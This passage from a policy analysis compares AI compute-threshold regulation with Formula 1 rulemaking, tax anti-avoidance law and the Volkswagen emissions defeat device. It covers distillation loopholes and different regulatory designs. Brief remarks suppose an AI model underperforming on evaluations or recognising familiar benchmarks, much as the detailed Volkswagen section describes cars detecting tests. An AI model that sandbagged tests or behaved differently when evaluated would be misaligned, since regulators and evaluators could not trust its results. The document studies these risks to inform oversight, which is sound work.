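Designation lets the regulator respond to loopholes it did not foresee. But Caputo suspects that the presumption could become the cut-off in practice. The Commission appears to have made no designations so far, which resembles the caution of Britain's accounting panel, but the Commission has had its full enforcement powers for only four months.

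### Several triggers at once

Adding a second threshold can make a law easier or harder to avoid. Suppose it would cost a developer $2 million to stay below a compute threshold and $20 million to stay below a capability threshold. If the law applies only to models above both, the developer can avoid it for $2 million. If it applies to models above either one, the developer has to stay below both, which costs about $22 million.

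California's SB 1047 first covered models that met either of two conditions: being trained with at least 10^26 operations or being expected to have similar capabilities. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an amendment loosened the rule by requiring both 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. SB 53's heavier duties also apply only when a combination of conditions is met, and legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

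Racing used the stricter form in 2026, when failing either the cold or the hot compression test made an engine illegal.

The objection to making either trigger sufficient is that each covers some harmless developers. *More on SB 53* points out that the law counts a company's whole revenue, including money unrelated to AI, and that revenue thresholds distort competition by imposing different costs on companies doing the same thing.

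### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of each model, with duties that begin when its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. In their view, regulators would otherwise face questions about compute that have several reasonable answers, such as whether repeated work counts when a failed training run restarts from an earlier point, or when training ends for a model that keeps learning from its users. A developer might also use a regulated model to discover a better design, then train a new model with that design below the threshold.

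None of these questions affects whether a company is covered if coverage depends on its total spending. The law could also impose duties that aren't tied to any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by employees. A related proposal would create an industry body whose rules bind all frontier developers. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering such a body, whose decisions could be appealed to a supervising agency and then to federal court.

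When a rule limits a whole organisation, people can argue about what counts as part of it, as happened with sister divisions in Formula 1. AI companies could move work to an affiliate or a friendly supplier to avoid such a limit.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that the special risks come from the models, and that the developers of those models vary considerably. A small company that distils someone else's powerful model could stay well below any spending threshold meant for the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of these largest developers in the United States at five to ten.

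### Advance rulings and a duty to disclose

A regulator could also let developers ask in confidence how it would treat a planned model, which would give honest developers some of the certainty that a broad standard takes away. British tax officials received many such questions about "hypothetical" transactions. McBarnet found that the officials disliked answering them but valued learning about the latest schemes from them.

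As in Formula 1, though, companies with the most valuable ideas may prefer not to ask the regulator about them. A duty to disclose would help, and it could require any provider selling a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP to report whether the model was distilled from a larger one and, if so, how much compute was used to train the larger model. British law already requires promoters of certain tax schemes to disclose them.

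McBarnet's evidence suggests that advisers would study every ruling to help them design the next scheme, and might treat even a failure to object as approval. Keeping rulings confidential slows them down, but outsiders then can't tell whether the regulator treats everyone alike. The secret settlement over Ferrari's engine drew the same complaint. A regulator could publish its reasoning after a delay, without the developer's name or technical details.

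### Should compute thresholds stay?

Dean Ball rejected compute thresholds in 2024, before he proposed company-based duties. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from the fact that compute is a cost. Every AI developer already wants to use less of it for the same result, and a threshold adds another reason to do so. By contrast, banks face heavier rules as they grow, but like most companies they want to grow anyway. Ball expected better algorithms, merged models and training across several sites to make thresholds less effective over time. Regulators would then have to choose between raising the threshold, which would leave smaller but equally capable models unregulated, and keeping it, which would eventually cover much of the industry.

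The objection partly applies to Ball's later proposal, since spending on research and computing is also a cost. But a company would have to shrink its whole programme to get below a spending threshold, not just change how it trained one model.

Transformer replied in 2024 that a compute threshold only has to identify which models deserve testing, and that restrictions should depend on the test results. Such a threshold is easy to apply and exempts nearly all start-ups. Transformer also thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that anyone would secretly train a frontier model, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government. Arnold and Bernardo also think training compute thresholds are difficult to circumvent, although they single out distillation as a real problem for them.

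Later evidence, including DeepSeek-R1's results, supports Ball on efficiency. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. This evidence weakens the case for a fixed threshold more than the case for using compute as a measure. Arnold and Bernardo note that when two models use the same amount of compute to answer, the one with more training compute still tends to do better. Compute can therefore help identify the strongest models of a given year, as long as somebody keeps updating the threshold.

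Transformer's case assumes a threshold that rises over time. Arnold and Bernardo called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warned that California would probably leave it out. The legislature then removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust which developers SB 53 covered, according to the California State Assembly, and provided for yearly recommendations instead.

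Ball's argument about distributed training looks weaker. Ball cited a Google DeepMind research method, but no developer that had used such a method to escape a threshold. Both the EU count and the new US rule on renting chips combine the computing power of sites that share the work.

Transformer is probably right that few companies would train a frontier model in secret and lie about it. But its cost argument is weaker in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 operations and a run of that size costs about $14 million by the estimate used earlier. The exemption for a parent's training also means a developer may not need to lie.

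The threshold still places little burden on most developers, since even the median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 is a small share of all models. It is less selective than Transformer argued for, because the EU imposes the heavier duties as soon as a model crosses the threshold, without waiting for test results. Ball and Transformer also disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball would accept reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute, and Transformer would accept a "similar capabilities" clause for models below the threshold, though it admits this is "a bit of a fudge".

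### One developer under the six designs

If the parent in the earlier example generates 4 trillion tokens of training text instead of 2 trillion, the 70-billion-parameter student's counted total rises to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Training the parent took another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which doesn't count toward the student's total, and the company keeps the parent in-house. At the computing prices used earlier, the parent cost about $50 million and the student about $13 million. The example assumes that the student is as capable as models in the systemic-risk class.

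Suppose there are also 20 harmless developers, each with one model of ordinary ability that cost $5–14 million to train. Five of them distilled their models from other companies' large models. Simply lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch the student, but it would also cost these 20 developers a total of $60–180 million a year, based on the earlier guess of $3–9 million each.

| Design | Would it catch the student? | Cost to the 20 harmless developers |
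|---|---|---|
| Ban on deliberately avoiding the threshold | Only with evidence of motive | Legal advice, mainly for the five that distil |
| Realistic tests for all models above 10^24 | Yes, unless it underperforms on the test | About $4 million per round |
| Presumption and designation | Yes, if the Commission learns enough to act | Almost nothing |
| Extra trigger for distilled models costing over $5 million | Yes | $15–45 million a year |
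| Duties on companies spending over $30 million a year on computing | Yes, if the law looks back over several years | Nothing, unless they have other large projects |
| Advance rulings, with a duty to disclose parent models | Not alone, but it would alert the Commission | About $0.2 million |

The testing figure is based on the earlier estimate of $200,000 of computation per model for a test with very long reasoning, and it excludes the regulator's costs. The disclosure figure is based on an assumed two weeks of a specialist's time per developer.

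The company-based trigger works here because the hidden parent is expensive to train. It would need to count spending over several years, since the company might train the parent in one year and sell the student in the next. It would fail if the threshold were much higher, but Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind companies whose systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If somebody else owned the parent, the student's developer would have spent only about $13 million, no more than some of the harmless companies.

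The ban on deliberate avoidance looks weakest, because the developer can truthfully say that a small model is cheaper to run. Disclosure combined with designation would cover the student model no matter who owned the parent, as long as the student's developer could find out roughly how large the parent was. It would also put very little burden on harmless developers. But it would work only if the Commission were willing to designate a model and defend the decision in court.

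## Where does the comparison between racing and AI break down?

Several conditions help racing officials deal with loopholes, and AI regulators have only some of them. For example, a racing team that objects to a ruling goes to the FIA's own judges, whose authority it accepted when it entered the championship. An AI developer that objects to a designation can instead take the European Commission to the EU's courts.

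### Contract and law

The Commission's power to demand documents gives it no advantage over the FIA, which can ask a team for documents or access to its premises at any time. During an investigation, the FIA can also copy data from the team's electronic devices. Refusing is itself a breach unless the law prevents the team from complying, and judges may assume that a document the team withheld would have hurt its case.

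AI regulators have the advantage of larger fines, at least in the EU, where a very large company could owe more than a billion euros. A law also binds companies that never agreed to it. The FIA can suspend a team from racing, which is severe, but it can't bring criminal charges.

Racing rules are easier to change than laws because teams agree to them by contract. A team that wants to race next year has to accept next year's rules. AI companies have made no such agreement, so closing a loophole in a law can require legislators to act, and a company that dislikes the result can keep its product out of Europe.

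### The number of competitors

Formula 1 allows at most 24 cars, two per team, so it can have no more than 12 teams. The experts who drafted the EU's safety code expected a roughly similar number of companies at the frontier of AI, between 5 and 15. A regulator can get to know that many companies well, which should make the loopholes they use easier to find.

The FIA knows about every car before it races, but AI regulators don't know about every model just below a compute threshold, where loopholes matter most. There are also more of these models than there are cars in a racing series. A developer can sell a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, without notifying the Commission.

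### What inspectors and rivals can see

A racing inspector can measure the part that the rule describes, but a regulator can't work out from a finished model's parameters alone how many operations went into training it. Training is over by the time anyone can buy the model, so the regulator has to rely on records from the developer or the data centre. This makes a false compute count harder to catch than an illegal wing.

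Testing a model's abilities is in one respect easier than testing an engine, which the FIA can't copy. A developer can give a regulator an exact copy of the model, and several testers can then work on it at once, under different conditions, without wearing it out.

AI companies can test rivals' models once they are on sale, but they can't see the evidence that matters for a compute threshold, such as the training data, the compute records or a parent model that never left the company. They also have less reason to look. A racing team can gain a place in the championship by getting a rival's car banned, whereas an AI company gains little by proving that a competitor's model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations rather than 9 × 10^24. Complaints from rivals expose many loopholes in racing, but AI regulators can't rely on them as much.

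### Seasons, shared interests and delay

The FIA's rules apply for one calendar year and carry over unless somebody amends them, so changes have a regular date, when teams are building new cars anyway. AI law has no exact equivalent, although California's yearly recommendations on its definitions come close. Developers release models throughout the year, so a new rule will always take effect while somebody is partway through a project. On the other hand, an AI regulator has no championship to disrupt, so it has less reason to wait once it has the power to act.

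Racing teams share an interest in competitive balance because close races attract viewers. This may help explain why rule changes can win support even from teams that stand to lose from them. AI companies share an interest in avoiding an accident that would bring stricter laws, but none of them benefits when its competitors catch up. An AI regulator should therefore expect less help in closing loopholes than a racing regulator. It also has less need to satisfy the companies, since it isn't trying to keep them evenly matched.

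The largest difference is how much harm a late response can do. If the FIA takes a year to ban a clever diffuser, the wrong team may win a title. People may already have been hurt by the time a regulator notices, a year late, that a dangerous model falls outside the rules, and if the developer has released the parameters, nobody can recall every copy. A response time that is acceptable in racing may therefore be too long for AI, even though delay doesn't make the loophole harder to close.

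### Chatham House on Formula 1 and finance

The short Chatham House commentary *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (July 2026) recommends several of the FIA's methods to financial regulators. It does not discuss loopholes or AI regulation.

Twelve drivers died during Formula 1 races from 1970 to 1999, and only one has since 2000. Chatham House credits this drop to highly detailed rules combined with innovations such as the halo, a titanium bar that protects the driver's head. It suggests that financial regulators should question their assumption that eliminating risk would cost too much.

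Crashes in racing are frequent, and engineers learn from each one what to fix. A regulator worried about an AI catastrophe that has never happened can't learn from a series of smaller ones in the same way, so it knows less about which details to put in the rules.

Chatham House also recommends more varied penalties, imposed faster and with fewer grounds for appeal. Varied penalties would suit AI because a regulator could respond to a small counting error without a huge fine. Limiting appeals is harder to justify, since AI companies did not choose their regulator. Formula 1 is also slower than the Chatham House commentary implies. Stewards can punish a driver during a race, but reviewing the teams' spending or closing a loophole usually takes months.

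The commentary's other main point is that the FIA blocks innovation in some areas and encourages it in others. It banned electronic driver aids in 1994, for example, and now requires sustainable fuel. Chatham House would like financial regulators to be more willing to block products such as stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and to push for progress in cybersecurity.

AI regulators can do a little of this through the way they count compute. The EU's exemption for safety testing removes a reason to cut back on it, while the exemption for a parent model's training makes distillation more attractive, probably unintentionally. Banning a technique outright would be much harder, because developers could go on using it in another country, whereas a technology that the FIA bans disappears from the whole championship. Chatham House acknowledges that international competition, lobbying and a lack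 of resources hold financial regulators back.

Its suggestion that regulators use digital tools to collect far more data carries over best. Data centres could report computing use automatically, so regulators would depend less on developers' own figures. This would help against false reports but not exemptions, because the Commission could know exactly how much compute a parent model had used and still have to leave it out of the student's total.

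### The Volkswagen diesel case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer match than most racing cars for one AI problem, products that recognise when they are being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures a car's exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car follows a published schedule of speeds on rollers. The main urban test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's software from engine-control code and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. It worked in three steps:

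1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within a range that allowed for a test. If so, it ran the pollution controls in full.
2. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time that had passed. It stored up to ten pairs of curves, which between them matched the known official tests.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software concluded that this was ordinary driving and weakened the controls.

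From 2009, some of the curves included an extra steering check. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software ruled out those tests, since a car on rollers does not need to steer.

The software could mistake some ordinary driving for a test and still work, as long as it never mistook a test for ordinary driving. General Motors had used a much cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. The official test ran with the air conditioning off, and switching it on changed the engine to a fuel mixture that prevented stalling but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine.

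Volkswagen had a practical reason to weaken its emissions controls. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the company's soot filters would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the standard required 120,000.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars in the United States. On the road, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

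Outside researchers exposed this, not a regulator or a rival. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on real roads, using portable equipment about the size of a couple of shoeboxes (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, while the third car, a BMW, passed (West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations*). Two of the three cars were also tested on rollers in California's laboratory, so the researchers could compare each car's emissions there and on the road (ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*).

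The university's news service dates the contract to 2014, but the researchers' own slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) record the first contact on 15 November 2012 and an award of about $69,000. The study came out in May 2014. California's air regulator and the EPA then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, 1,037 days after the first contact. The earliest affected cars were from the 2009 model year. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements.

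This was cheating rather than a loophole, because US law already banned any device that made pollution controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions. The ban depended on what the device did, so the EPA did not have to argue about the purpose of the rule. But even a well-written ban was no use until somebody tested the cars outside the laboratory.

Outsiders could use part of this method on AI. They can buy access to a model, just as the researchers could obtain a Volkswagen, and compare its behaviour in ordinary use with its official test results, but they can't measure its training compute that way. Inspecting the model's internals is also harder than inspecting engine software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a possible defeat device in 406 of them. An AI model's parameters contain no comparable list of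 conditions to search for, and a model might learn to recognise a familiar benchmark without anyone having programmed it to.

### Anti-avoidance rules in tax

Tax law is a better comparison than racing for gaps in wording. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the benefit of an arrangement that obeys the wording of the law but has no real purpose except to save tax. Canada's rule applies when the taxpayer gained a tax benefit, the transaction was mainly meant to produce that benefit, and it frustrated the purpose of the provision it relied on.

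The Supreme Court of Canada's staff summary of *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) describes a struggling drug-research company that had about C$90 million in unused losses and other tax credits but too little income to use them. Canadian law stops a company from using old losses in a new business after somebody else acquires control of it. In 2008 an investment firm, Matco, made a deal that gave it great influence over the company but never a majority of the voting shares. Matco found a fund manager that turned the company into an investment business, which then claimed nearly C$65 million in deductions for 2009 to 2012.

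The Tax Court found that the company had acted mainly to avoid tax but had not abused the law. An appeal court disagreed, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the company by seven votes to one. It held that Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control, so the deal achieved what the provision was meant to prevent. British companies had used a similar gap between voting shares and real control to hide debts, and Parliament had to rewrite the definition to stop them. Canada did not need a rewrite because its general rule already covered the deal. The company lost deductions it had already claimed, whereas most racing teams kept their results.

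York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) acknowledges that the general anti-avoidance rule "invariably injects some uncertainty", though it also says the ruling makes clear that a functionally equivalent result will probably fail. The judges disagreed about whether this deal was abusive, and the final decision came 15 years after the deal.

A rule like Canada's might not catch the distilled student model described earlier. The student arguably defeats the purpose of the threshold, but its developer could win on motive by saying that it distilled the model to make it cheaper to run. The rule would work better against a developer that gave its synthetic data to rivals solely to keep the compute out of its count. Designation under the AI Act avoids the problem because the Commission has to show only what the model can do.

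### Lessons that do not depend on racing

The diesel and tax cases support some of the same lessons without relying on racing. Companies designed products around a fixed, published test when doing so was profitable, and Nvidia did the same with export limits. Testing under real driving conditions exposed Volkswagen, and judging a deal by its result stopped a taxpayer from exploiting the wording of the tax code. Both remedies worked without racing's contracts, seasons or small group of competitors.

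The evidence for relying on rivals is weaker outside racing. In the diesel case, a non-profit had to pay for the tests, and AI regulators should probably plan to fund such testing themselves.

The speed at which racing officials act is also a poor guide to AI regulation. Outside racing, the Volkswagen investigation took nearly three years from the first contact with the university, and the Canadian case took 15 years from the deal to the final ruling. A tax authority can wait because it can recover the money later. An AI regulator could fine a company years afterwards, which might deter others, but the fine would not undo any harm the model had already done.
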